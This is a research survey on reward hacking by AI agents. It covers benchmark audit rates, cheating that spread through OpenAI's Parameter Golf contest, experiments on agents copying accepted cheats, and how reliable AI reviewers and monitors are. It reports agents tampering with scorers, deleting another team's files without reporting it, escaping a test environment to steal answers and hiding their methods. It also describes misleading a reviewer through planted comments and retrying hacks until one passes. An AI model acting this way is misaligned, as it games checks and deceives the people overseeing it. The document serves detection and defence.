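Reading all the logs mattered because the exploits were rare. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. On OWE-Bench, a random check of 50 attempts would have had a 52% chance of missing all 38 known exploits and an 87% chance of missing all eight that earned points. The AI reviewers may also have missed some, so the true total could be higher than 38.

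Ordinary overfitting distorted scores far more than cheating did. Cole and colleagues could compare scores on visible and hidden cases for 21 tasks, and agents scored about 18 points higher on the visible cases, which they had been given. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on the visible cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, asked to speed up a small version of the Python language, sped up the practice programs instead. A reviewer looking only for tampering would probably pass such work, though it earns little credit on hidden cases.

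### How much do current models differ?

Models differ widely in how often they cheat when a task gives them the chance. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models for reward hacking. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

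Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

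The rates below come from Gray Swan and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
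| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the rates are based on only 25 scenarios. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others gets a rate of 4%, which could account for the whole difference between Astra and the two Claude models. One scenario couldn't account for Grok's rate of 50.9%, since a model has to cheat in at least 13 scenarios to average that much. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate, as Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

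A low average doesn't rule out serious incidents elsewhere. OpenAI's models did best on this test, but InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Why rates from different audits don't match

Grok 4.7 was also tested on OWE-Bench. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempted exploits there, 5.3%, so Grok's was no higher. Grok's rate on Gray Swan's test was at least nine times its rate on OWE-Bench. Both figures can be right because the two audits used different tasks and counted different behavior. Cole and colleagues looked for agents that pursued the score without doing the engineering. Gray Swan would count deleting another team's files to finish a job as cheating, but that might not fit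 Cole and colleagues' definition.

The audits in this section don't even count the same unit:

| Audit | What it counted | What the agents were asked to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Attempts containing an exploit | Solve the task | 1.3% |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | Ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Zhong and colleagues | Tasks that at least one attack passed | Pass without solving the task | 16% |
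| Wang and colleagues | Tasks that one exploit passed | Find the exploit with the highest score | Nearly all tasks on nine of ten benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues | Configurations with a confirmed leak | Nothing, since people examined records | Four of nine |

Even within one experiment, the rate can depend on what is counted. Zhong and colleagues attacked the original Terminal-Bench judges without hints, making three attempts per task. Of all attempts, 39% succeeded, but 56% of tasks had at least one success. On OWE-Bench, the rate is 1.3% for attempted exploits and 0.3% for those that earned points.

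The cheating rates that audits report also depend on how they detect cheating. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It used an AI reviewer that may have missed cases, so it describes its rates as lower bounds. NIST analysed old logs that staff had collected for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied between benchmarks. People confirmed each successful case of cheating that NIST reported, which guards against false positives but can't recover cases the software missed. NIST therefore asks readers to treat its figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

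Comparisons within one audit are safer if every model had the same tasks, instructions and reviewers. To compare two audits, researchers could have both teams' reviewers read the same logs. If both teams flagged the same attempts, the difference in their published rates would have to come from the tasks, the models or the way they counted.

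## What happened when agents flooded open competitions?

Anyone can enter an open contest, and entrants can often read one another's code before the contest ends. If most of them use AI agents, a new method can spread within hours, whether or not the rules allow it. This happened in OpenAI's Parameter Golf in spring 2026, where entrants and organisers argued about the rules in public.

### Parameter Golf's task and its reviewers

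Entrants had to fit their code and compressed weights into 16 million bytes and train the model in ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The judge then scored the model, in bits per byte, on how well it predicted a fixed sample of web text. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, which means it gave the correct byte a probability of about 43% (as a geometric average). A score of 1 corresponds to 50%, and a score of 0.1 to 93%.

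In *Parameter Golf: What Really Works?*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected 2,037 pull requests from 18 March to 30 April and reduced them to 1,810 submissions. The best verified score fell to about 1.12 in the first six days, but took another five weeks to reach 1.058. A single technique rarely improved a score by more than 1%, so large jumps deserved a closer look.

Most submissions never reached the record leaderboard, where OpenAI reran every entry. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found 61 submissions whose scores OpenAI had verified, about 3% of the total. Entrants reported the other scores themselves. On days when hundreds of submissions arrived, OpenAI relied on a bot built on Codex to flag some for people to read. OpenAI also ran a separate track for experimental ideas, where it cared less about the score.

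Entrants did much of the sorting themselves. One, notapplica, used a coding agent to run a "Live Updates" bulletin that explained the leading methods. Another built a dashboard, *parameter golf experiment lab*, that listed more than 793 submissions and let users filter them by whether their methods seemed legal. OpenAI thought such tools helped less experienced entrants avoid common invalid approaches.

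### The dispute over n-gram caches

The largest dispute was over a method called an n-gram cache. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, the short pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. As the program scores the test text, it counts how often each token has followed each short sequence so far. When a sequence appears again, the program combines these counts with the model's prediction. The rules let programs learn from text they had already scored, so the method seemed legal.

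On 25 March, *Podracing* (newjordan, 2026) used such a cache to improve a score from 1.1202 to 1.0461. One of the organisers, valerio-oai, closed the entry because it lacked training logs and seemed to use training data during evaluation, but called the cache itself "at least directionally legal" and invited newjordan to resubmit. The organiser had noticed that the program calculated the mixed probability only for the correct next token, but thought this merely saved time.

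A model has to divide 100% probability among all possible next tokens before it sees the correct one. These programs kept their counts in a table with a fixed number of slots, about 4.2 million in newjordan's entry, and used both the run and the correct next token to choose a slot. Different combinations could share a slot, which made the counts too high.

Suppose that a run has appeared ten times and that only four tokens can follow it (the numbers are invented):

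| Next token | True count | Count found in its slot | Probability claimed | Probability after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 90% | 30% |
| B | 3 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| C | 1 | 7 | 70% | 23% |
| D | 0 | 6 | 60% | 20% |

The program's probabilities for the four possible next tokens add up to 300%. If the next token is D, the program looks up only D's probability, 60%, for a loss of 0.74 bits. A correct program would look up all four, divide D's probability by the total and get 20%, for a loss of 2.32 bits. The faulty program gets a low loss whichever token comes next, and it can't detect the error because it never looks up the other three.

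Later on 25 March, *Record: First Legal Sub-1.0 BPB* (Asukabot0) combined runs of several lengths and gave the counts more weight when the model was unsure. The score fell from 1.1271 to 0.9674. *Record: Two-Pass N-gram Rescoring* (himanshudongre, 2026) then reached 0.1434 by rescoring the first 15 of 63 chunks of text with the counts from the whole text.

Other entrants questioned the second pass. MatoTeziTanka pointed out that the early chunks now benefited from later text. himanshudongre compared it to rereading a book's first chapter after finishing the book, and argued that the model's weights had not changed and that the counts did not show which predictions had been right. newjordan replied that knowing how often each answer occurs in a test already gives you information about the answers. valerio-oai agreed with the critics and closed the entry, because the program was scoring tokens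 it had already learned from.

But the second pass can't have been the whole problem, because himanshudongre's last chunk had already reached 0.12 on the first. *Record: PhraseCache* (RoyiRa, 2026) scored every token only once and still reached 0.1003, which would require the program to predict ordinary web text with an average probability of 93% per byte.

According to Maio in *Return to the Competition*, OpenAI banned the caches on 27 March. valerio-oai closed Asukabot0's and RoyiRa's entries, explaining in both cases that the hashed caches did not renormalise the probabilities correctly and used the target token to calculate the mixture. That was two days after the encouraging comment on newjordan's entry, and the entry that claimed 0.00000035 bits per byte had already appeared.

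OpenAI objected to how these programs calculated probabilities, so a cache that calculated them correctly could still be legal. In notes posted under Asukabot0's pull request, another entrant reported a gain of 0.0029 from a properly normalised version, compared with 0.1597 from Asukabot0's cache. The programs differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that very little of the original gain was real.

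### How agents copied the caches

GitHub shows when a pull request is mentioned in changes to someone's own copy of a project, so outsiders can trace how the method spread between entrants. On the day Asukabot0 posted the 0.9674 entry, newjordan adopted its method and reported 0.9625 in a change that lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. A day later, another entrant's notes listed the cache as the top priority and described it as 50 to 80 times more valuable than any change to the model's design.

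The entrant sunnypatneedi kept strategy notes through Claude Code sessions. On 26 March, the notes listed aamodbhatt's *Record: Budgeted Two-Pass N-gram Backoff* (2026) as "likely legal" at 0.1181 and put building a cache ahead of improving the model. valerio-oai later closed aamodbhatt's entry for the same reason as himanshudongre's.

OpenAI also found that, across the contest, agents sometimes copied other agents' rule-breaking entries that scored unusually well and developed the invalid idea further. Agents had good reason to copy, since most successful entries built on earlier ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that 968 submissions used the same legitimate compression method, which stores each weight in six bits. An agent that tries to improve the best entry is doing what the contest rewards, and it will do the same when that entry is invalid.

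The entrants were open about their work. They credited one another and published their code, and many included a compliance checklist. RoyiRa's entry passed every item on its checklist, which covered the time limits, file size and order of scoring, but not whether the probabilities added up to 100%.

Maio was more careful at first, adding the cache switched off with a note that people were still debating its legality, but then submitted an entry that used it and scored 0.9642. Maio called the ban a "rug pull" and complained that the official leaderboard had not changed since 19 March, which left entrants unsure of their ranking. Entrants looking for the current best method had to rely on pull requests that nobody had checked.

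News of the ban spread the same way the method had. By 31 March, sunnypatneedi's notes listed the caches as illegal and gave the reason. A week later, the notes flagged a new entry at 0.396 because its method resembled the banned ones. Bortlesboat (2026), who had reached 0.3461, withdrew an entry on 4 April. A week after that, MatoTeziTanka searched the code and found the same faulty pattern, word for word, in ten entries besides the one OpenAI had already ruled on.

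Nobody has a reliable count of the invalid entries. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 submissions scoring below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but Asukabot0's score of 0.9674 would pass that filter. They also found that mixing in n-gram counts was the only technique that still clearly helped among the strongest submissions. Some of that apparent benefit may come from caches that OpenAI disallowed.

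### SLOT and the flip test

Within days of the ban, entrants were using another disputed method, called SLOT. It freezes the trained model and, for each stretch of test text, trains a small set of corrections before calculating the score. The standard version trains them on the same tokens it is about to score. *Record: Scored-Position SLOT* (resouer, 2026) reached 0.9300 this way on 1 April, and Maio later got 0.7406 by training the corrections for more steps.

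Another entrant devised a check called the flip test, which changes one token and checks whether the predictions at other positions change. If a program predicts from left to right, changing a later token can't affect an earlier prediction. With standard SLOT, changing a token affected other predictions every time. On 5 April, resouer withdrew the entry and replaced it with one that learned only from text it had already scored. The replacement passed the test and scored 1.0046.

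Maio also tried restricting SLOT to earlier text and concluded that the restriction removed 95% of its benefit. But Maio reports scores of 1.1775 with the restricted version and 1.1602 without SLOT. Since lower is better, the restricted version would have made the model slightly worse.

Entrants turned these arguments into a guide with four conditions:

1. Each prediction may depend only on earlier text.
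2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.
3. The program must score a token before it learns from it.
4. It must go through the text once, from left to right.

The faulty caches break the second condition, and standard SLOT breaks the other three. MatoTeziTanka wrote a program that searched submissions for known violations, using patterns from about 65 entries reviewed by hand, and posted AI-drafted reviews on the pull requests. One of these reviews recommended that OpenAI close *Record: SLOT-24 + Pre-quant TTT* (stukenov, 2026), which had scored 0.7094. After MatoTeziTanka flagged the same kind of training in another person's entry, that person turned the training off and posted a much worse score of 3.2483, measured on a small desktop machine.

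These reviewers could only recommend decisions. On 11 April, MatoTeziTanka was still asking OpenAI to rule on SLOT, and at least six pull requests were pending a ruling. Meanwhile, some entrants took an open entry as a sign of approval. One set of notes, written with Claude, listed SLOT as "confirmed competition-legal" and cited two pull requests that OpenAI had not ruled on. The best verified score of the contest was 1.058, so none of the low SLOT scores became a verified record.

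### Do agents copy cheats they see accepted?

The contest doesn't show why agents copied invalid methods, because people were directing them and the rules were unclear. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested copying under controlled conditions. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

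Agents in teams could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code, usually with an automatic label of "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid changed the contents of this file and compared how often agents cheated. The results below are for the model GPT-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
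| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between them mean little. But a single sentence in the instructions had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty file without that sentence.

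The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied by model. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% of attempts, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. With one planted cheater per network and no warnings from honest agents, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task, so the average rate across these networks may not apply to other tasks.

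Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When agents could see one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

This fits some of what happened in Parameter Golf. The caches spread after an organiser encouraged the idea, and at least one entrant treated unreviewed SLOT entries as approved. An early, clear ruling might have prevented a lot of wasted work, though one contest isn't enough evidence to prove that.

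Vaid's agents, however, broke a rule they could see. When people first copied the n-gram cache, an organiser's public comment had suggested it was legal, and the flaw was hard to see. The changes that spread the cache often list Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, but the only Claude model Vaid tested was a later one, which never copied the cheat. An honest misunderstanding explains the early copying at least as well as a tendency to imitate accepted cheats.

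After the ban, most of the entrants whose reactions are visible dropped the caches. In Vaid's experiment with the AI reviewer, about a third of agents still cheated after seeing an example of a cheat, which was almost always labelled as rejected. Entrants had more reason to stop because a banned method would use up their computing time and earn nothing, a loss Vaid's agents didn't face.

### How KernelGuard turns findings into rules

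Three GPU MODE contests for AMD chips received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day, compared with an average of 42 a day in Parameter Golf. The judging code was public, and entrants found several ways to fool it. During this period the organisers added KernelGuard, a system that combines fixed rules, a physical floor and an AI reviewer.

Suppose an agent submits a program that saves its answers during one call and returns them in the next, using a trick that nobody has seen before:

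1. KernelGuard first compares the code with fixed rules for known exploits, such as tampering with the timer. The trick is new, so no rule matches.
2. It then compares the reported time with the physical floor. Looking up an answer also takes time, so the program can stay above the floor and pass.
3. An AI reviewer, which can use tools and has the job of looking for cheating, reads the code and finds that the program returns old answers.
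4. If the reviewer's confidence is high, KernelGuard turns the finding into a new fixed rule.

When another agent copies the trick, KernelGuard can catch it at the first step without using an AI reviewer. This suits contests in which invalid methods spread by copying. A fixed rule would also have found the ten Parameter Golf entries with the same faulty line. But if an agent rewrites the code, the rule may miss it, and the AI reviewer would have to catch it again.

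A new rule can also catch honest programs that resemble cheating ones. SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* describes an audit mode that runs the old and new versions of the detector on submissions people have already reviewed, so an organiser can see whether a new rule changes any correct decisions. The software also has a stricter setting for manual review, which flags more submissions.

Baslak and colleagues report that the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after they added KernelGuard. At the old rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked.

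This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could account for some of the fall. An agent can submit thousands of times, so a few accounts may have produced most of the early hacks. If so, the rate would have dropped sharply once they stopped for any reason. Entrants also tend to change their approach as a contest goes on. A fairer test would have used KernelGuard on randomly chosen contests and left it off the others during the same weeks.

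The count also leaves out hacks that nobody recognised. That could affect the two periods differently, because people had longer to study the early exploits and could write rules for them. If about 1,260 hacks had gone unnoticed in the later period, the true rate would not have fallen. That many misses seems unlikely with an AI reviewer looking for new exploits, but a few hundred would make the improvement much smaller than it appears. Organisers could check by having people read a random sample of accepted submissions. If they read about 800 and found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.37% of the accepted entries were hacked.

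### A contest that expected agents

The FlashInfer contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, in which SyFI won, was specifically for AI-generated programs for graphics chips. Its two modes were defined by how much the human did, so entrants knew that agents were allowed.

In SyFI's account, the agents first wrote each program in Triton, a language that makes experiments quick, and then translated the working version into CUDA, which gives more control over the chip. They then measured where the program was slow, changed it and measured again. The human on the team chose which problem to work on next and suggested approaches, but never opened the program's source code.

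syhya (2026) joined the same contest mainly to study how coding agents can keep producing good programs when they get clear feedback. Entrants like this have a reason to describe what their agents did, which makes a rule about human involvement easier to follow. It is still hard to enforce from the finished program alone. These are also accounts by entrants, so they can't establish whether the contest had fewer invalid submissions than Parameter Golf.

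### Public code and repeatable scores

All these contests set tasks that a computer could score again, which was essential with so many submissions, but scores were sometimes hard to reproduce. Maio rented machines with the same type of chip in different regions and found that one trained 2.4 times faster than another. With a ten-minute limit, the faster machine processes more training data and produces a better model. In one of GPU MODE's NVIDIA contests, according to KernelBot's notes on its published data, measurements on the organisers' own hardware became unreliable partway through, so they started a second leaderboard on a different service. An organiser who gets a worse score than the entrant should therefore rule out a slow machine before suspecting the entry.

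People still had to judge entries when a program could reproduce a score but not show that it was valid. The faulty caches gave nearly the same result with every random seed, so rerunning them would only have confirmed their scores. Somebody had to understand how they calculated probabilities. OpenAI kept that work manageable by having people review mainly flagged entries and the record leaderboard. GPU MODE had experts write KernelGuard's first rules.

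The contests differed in when they published entrants' code. Parameter Golf's pull requests were public from the start, so an agent could copy an invalid entry before any organiser had looked at it. *KernelBot*, the paper that introduced GPU MODE's platform, describes releasing all submissions at the end of each competition. Waiting until then gives organisers time to remove invalid entries before others can learn from them. In Parameter Golf, it would also have slowed useful copying and prevented outsiders from running the flip test or finding the faulty line in ten other entries. A shorter delay, just long enough for an automatic check and a first ruling on any new method, might keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

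## How reliable are AI reviewers?

Organisers tend to learn of an AI reviewer's false accusations because entrants complain, but missed hacks can stay on a leaderboard indefinitely because usually nobody rechecks the entries the reviewer passes. To find out how many hacks a reviewer misses, an organiser has to test it on submissions that people have already judged.

### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

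An AI reviewer gets a set of rules, the submission and usually its score. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to review GPU kernels. Each model received the reference program, the submitted code, and the code's measured speed and memory use. It then chose one of five labels (legitimate, speed hack, memory hack, both kinds of hack, or uncertain) and explained its choice.

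Reviewing how an agent worked requires more than its finished code. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also gives its AI reviewers a record of the files the agent read and wrote, the calls it made to the scoring program, and recomputed scores. The reviewers decide whether the improvement was genuine and highlight the evidence, so a person can check that passage without reading the whole log.

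Other reviewers return a number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models rate suspicion from 0 to 10, and ratings past a threshold are flagged. Models use different parts of the scale, so each model needs its own threshold for each kind of task. The target false-positive rate is 5%, which would mean 100 false flags among 2,000 honest submissions.

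### Precision and recall

Suppose a contest receives 100 submissions, ten of which are hacks. An AI reviewer flags 12 submissions, and eight of those are hacks.

precision = hacks flagged ÷ all flags = 8 ÷ 12 = 67%

recall = hacks flagged ÷ all hacks = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of hacks that the reviewer catches. This reviewer misses two hacks and wrongly flags four honest entries. It judges 94 of the 100 submissions correctly, but a reviewer that passed everything would get 90 right, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when hacks are rare.

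Recall takes more work to measure than precision. People can calculate precision by checking the 12 flagged entries, but for recall they also have to look for hacks among the 88 that passed.

### Two reviewers and 453 kernels

Zhang and colleagues used AI reviewers as a final check. They had already tested the kernels on larger, smaller and negative inputs, and compared them with a faster version of the standard software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each of the 453 kernels that still passed the tests and beat that software.

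| Flagged by | Kernels | What Zhang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6 | Four genuine hacks and two legitimate kernels |
| Claude only | 8 | Incorrect simplifications with errors too small for the tests to catch |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly different behaviour on unusual inputs, such as invalid numbers |
| Neither model | 405 | No reported human check |

The models agreed on whether to flag 411 kernels, or 91%, but they would have agreed on about 89% if each had flagged the same number of kernels at random. Of the 48 kernels that at least one model flagged, both flagged only six.

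Human review cleared two of those six, so flags from both models had a precision of 67%. Recall is unknown because there was no reported check of the 405 kernels that neither model flagged.

The AI reviewers caught errors that every test had missed. One task was to calculate an average over a table of about a billion entries, and a kernel by Kimi K2.6 matched a list of values to the table's rows instead of its columns. This barely changed the average on the random numbers used in testing, so the kernel passed and appeared 8.3 times faster than the standard software. Both reviewers found the mistake in the code.

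The two kernels that people cleared had loops of a fixed length, which programmers often use to make kernels faster. One loop always ran 64 times because the task always had 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues had told the reviewers to consider whether a kernel would work for arbitrary inputs, not just the shapes in the test. The benchmark didn't require that, so the stricter instructions probably caused both false positives.

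One of the four confirmed hacks is debatable too. The task was to multiply a long row of numbers and record the product at each step. The test numbers lay between 0 and 1, so the product soon became too small for the chip to represent and turned into zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped there and left zeros in the remaining places. Claude wrote in its review that this would give wrong answers on other inputs. But once the product is zero, every later product is also zero, unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid number. GPT-5.5 noted this exception when reviewing its own kernel. A person who read only the two matching verdicts would not have noticed that Claude's explanation was wrong.

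### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI reviewer that can open files and search logs. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to check coding agents that had to build other agents to solve maths, science and programming problems. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to check agents that were training language models.

| | Lu and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
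|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6, running in Codex |
| What it had to find | Eight kinds of cheating, including stored answers, forbidden models, access to restricted files, repeated guessing and tampering with the score | Twelve kinds of change to training, text generation, scoring or reporting, including forbidden training data and hidden failures |
| What it returned | "Clean", "suspicious" or "cheating", with file names and line numbers | What happened, whether it broke a rule, and the evidence |
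| What people checked | Eight runs designed to provoke cheating | Every hack the auditor identified |

Lu and colleagues needed some runs that cheated to test their auditor, but the models almost always refused direct requests to cheat. The researchers therefore withheld the key that the new agents needed to call a language model, which made the task very hard to complete honestly. Seven of the eight runs broke the rules, and the auditor agreed with a human annotator about all eight.

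This is encouraging but weak evidence. An auditor that was right only 70% of the time would still get eight out of eight about once in 17 attempts. The test included only one honest run, so it provides almost no evidence about false positives. In the main experiment, the auditor flagged five of 117 runs, none of which had managed to inflate its test score.

Du and colleagues had experts recheck every hack that GPT-6 identified. They report high agreement but haven't yet published figures. If GPT-6 missed the hacks in a submission, that submission would have counted as clean. Missed hacks could therefore affect their main comparison, in which hacks appeared in 0.0% of their own system's submissions, 8.2% of Claude Code's and 32.9% of Codex's.

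### When a model reads only the transcript

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) provide a more demanding test in *BenchShield*. They selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and had people label the hacks. Hacks appeared in 69% of the trajectories, but this rate is not typical because the collection includes runs in which someone deliberately elicited cheating.

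A model that read only the transcripts was right 36% of the time. It flagged 35% of the hacks and 62.5% of the honest runs, so a flagged run was more likely to be honest than an unflagged one.

BenchShield, the researchers' own system, was 96% accurate. It uses records kept by the software that runs the evaluation, which include details a transcript leaves out, such as how the scoring program received its inputs and where the final score came from. Better records may not explain the entire gap in accuracy, because the test compared two different detectors and the researchers had built one of them.

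In one task, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent did this from the files it was given, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them. Both got full marks, and neither submitted file showed where the answers came from. A reviewer would have needed a record of what each agent did to know which one had copied.

Models may struggle to identify the step where an agent cheated, even with a record of every command. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HackBench to test this and concludes that current agents can't do it well enough.

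### An honest kernel flagged as a hack

METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge invites people to write a fast kernel, which Claude then checks for reward hacking. One entrant, aaronjohnson, describes a false positive in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*. The entrant had added a standard setting that can reduce the time a kernel spends waiting for memory. The kernel gave correct answers, and in its written review Claude called it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking. The system still reported reward hacking and kept the kernel off the leaderboard.

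The setting hadn't helped, since the kernel processed about 423,000 elements a second, compared with about 430,000 for the entrant's baseline. The verdict contradicted the written review, so the fault may lie in the software that turned Claude's answer into a decision. The entrant filed a bug report, but the cause remains unclear, and the only account is the entrant's own. An organiser could guard against this kind of error by sending a case to a person whenever the verdict and the written review disagree.

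That kernel used an ordinary technique, and unusual ones are probably at greater risk. New records and hacks both often come from code that is much faster or simpler than anything before it. Lu and colleagues told their auditor to treat a very high score from very simple code as a possible sign of cheating, but only if the code clearly couldn't have earned the score. Yet the best agents in their reasoning tests used simple methods, such as generating several answers and taking a majority vote.

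A kernel can also skip work legitimately. One KernelBench task takes an average twice, although the second average changes nothing. Simplifying the calculation made it more than ten times faster, and Zhang and colleagues accepted this as a genuine improvement. Their instructions told the AI reviewers to consider whether a kernel performed every operation in the reference program, but also allowed valid simplifications, so the reviewers had to work out whether the mathematics was right.

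An average false-positive rate can hide a high error rate on honest entries that use new methods. Imagine 1,000 honest entries, ten of which use a new method. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary entries and 30% of the new ones, it flags about 23 in total. The average rate is only 2.3%, but the leaderboard would lose three of the ten entries that use a new method. An organiser should therefore measure the error rate separately on past entries that surprised people and turned out to be valid.

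False positives can also affect entries that nobody flags. Entrants may leave out an unfamiliar technique if they know it might get them accused of cheating, as aaronjohnson warns. The organiser would never find out what those entrants could have achieved.

### How a reviewer can be misled

An entrant could put a message to the AI reviewer in a code comment, for example that the organisers have already approved the method. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues warned their reviewers about such messages in the instructions they gave them. Organisers could remove comments before the review. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, remove them to recognise duplicate programs. But a message could also appear in a variable name or in an agent's log, which the reviewer has to read.

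AI reviewers may also overlook exploits they haven't been told about. Tehrani and colleagues gave their reviewer a list of known hacks and a separate label for unfamiliar ones, but the label helps only if the model recognises an exploit that nobody has described to it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models tended to dismiss some hacks as poor engineering, even after more specific instructions. Fixed rules like KernelGuard's don't help with the first case of an exploit either.

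A reviewer may also miss exploits when it is the same model as the submitter. A model that mistakes an exploit for a clever optimisation when writing code may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Tehrani and colleagues had GPT-5 review kernels written by a further-trained version of GPT-5. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 audited its own runs and flagged none of them, though there may have been nothing to flag.

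There is some evidence that models can find fault with their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each flagged kernels it had written. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built benchmarks and reviewed them. One review found that a file presented as a book chapter was a copy of a university school's homepage. We can't tell from these cases how many errors the models missed. To find out, researchers could have several models review the same submissions, including their own, and compare the results with human labels.

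Muse Spark could expose the false chapter because it had both the stored file and the description. AI reviewers often have mainly the agent's own account, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that models trusted such accounts too readily. This is risky because agents in one 2026 incident tried to hide how they had got their answers.

### Which safeguards help?

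Recording evidence outside the agent's reach probably helps most, given how poorly the transcript-only model did in Zheng and colleagues' test. The organiser's software can log file access and network requests where the agent can't edit them. Du and colleagues keep an append-only record of experiments, so nobody can quietly remove a failed run. But the organiser has to control the machine, which is difficult on leaderboards where companies run their own agents. Someone also has to interpret the log, because downloading a file from a public website may be legitimate research in one task and cheating in another.

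A reviewer also needs a way to report that the evidence is insufficient. BenchShield has an "inconclusive" verdict for this. Du and colleagues don't let auditors count an unknown result as clean or drop it from the figures. These rules prevent missing logs from making a system look honest, but they also create more work for people, so a reviewer that returns "unknown" for half of all entries won't save much time.

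Requiring two different models to agree before accusing an entrant can reduce false accusations, but it will miss more hacks. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, this rule would have let through the eight incorrect kernels that only Claude flagged. Two models can also make the same mistake. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, every model wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of honest trajectories. At that rate, every model would wrongly accuse the same 70 of 2,000 honest entrants.

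It seems better to let either model refer an entry to a person, and to penalise nobody until that person has checked the evidence. At half an hour per kernel, people would have spent 24 hours reading the 48 flagged kernels, compared with about 227 hours for all 453. Organisers could also sample the entries that passed, as they could to check KernelGuard, but reading 100 of the 405 unflagged kernels would have taken another 50 hours. Even if they had found no hacks in that sample, they could have been 95% confident only that no more than ten remained, and ten is more than twice the number the audit confirmed.

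Organisers can also let entrants run the reviewer before they submit, as Terminal-Bench has promised to do. An honest entrant who gets a false flag can then ask for a ruling before the deadline, but a dishonest one can test versions of a hack until one passes, which an agent could do without human help. If a reviewer catches 80% of hacks and its verdicts on different versions are independent, an entrant who tries ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

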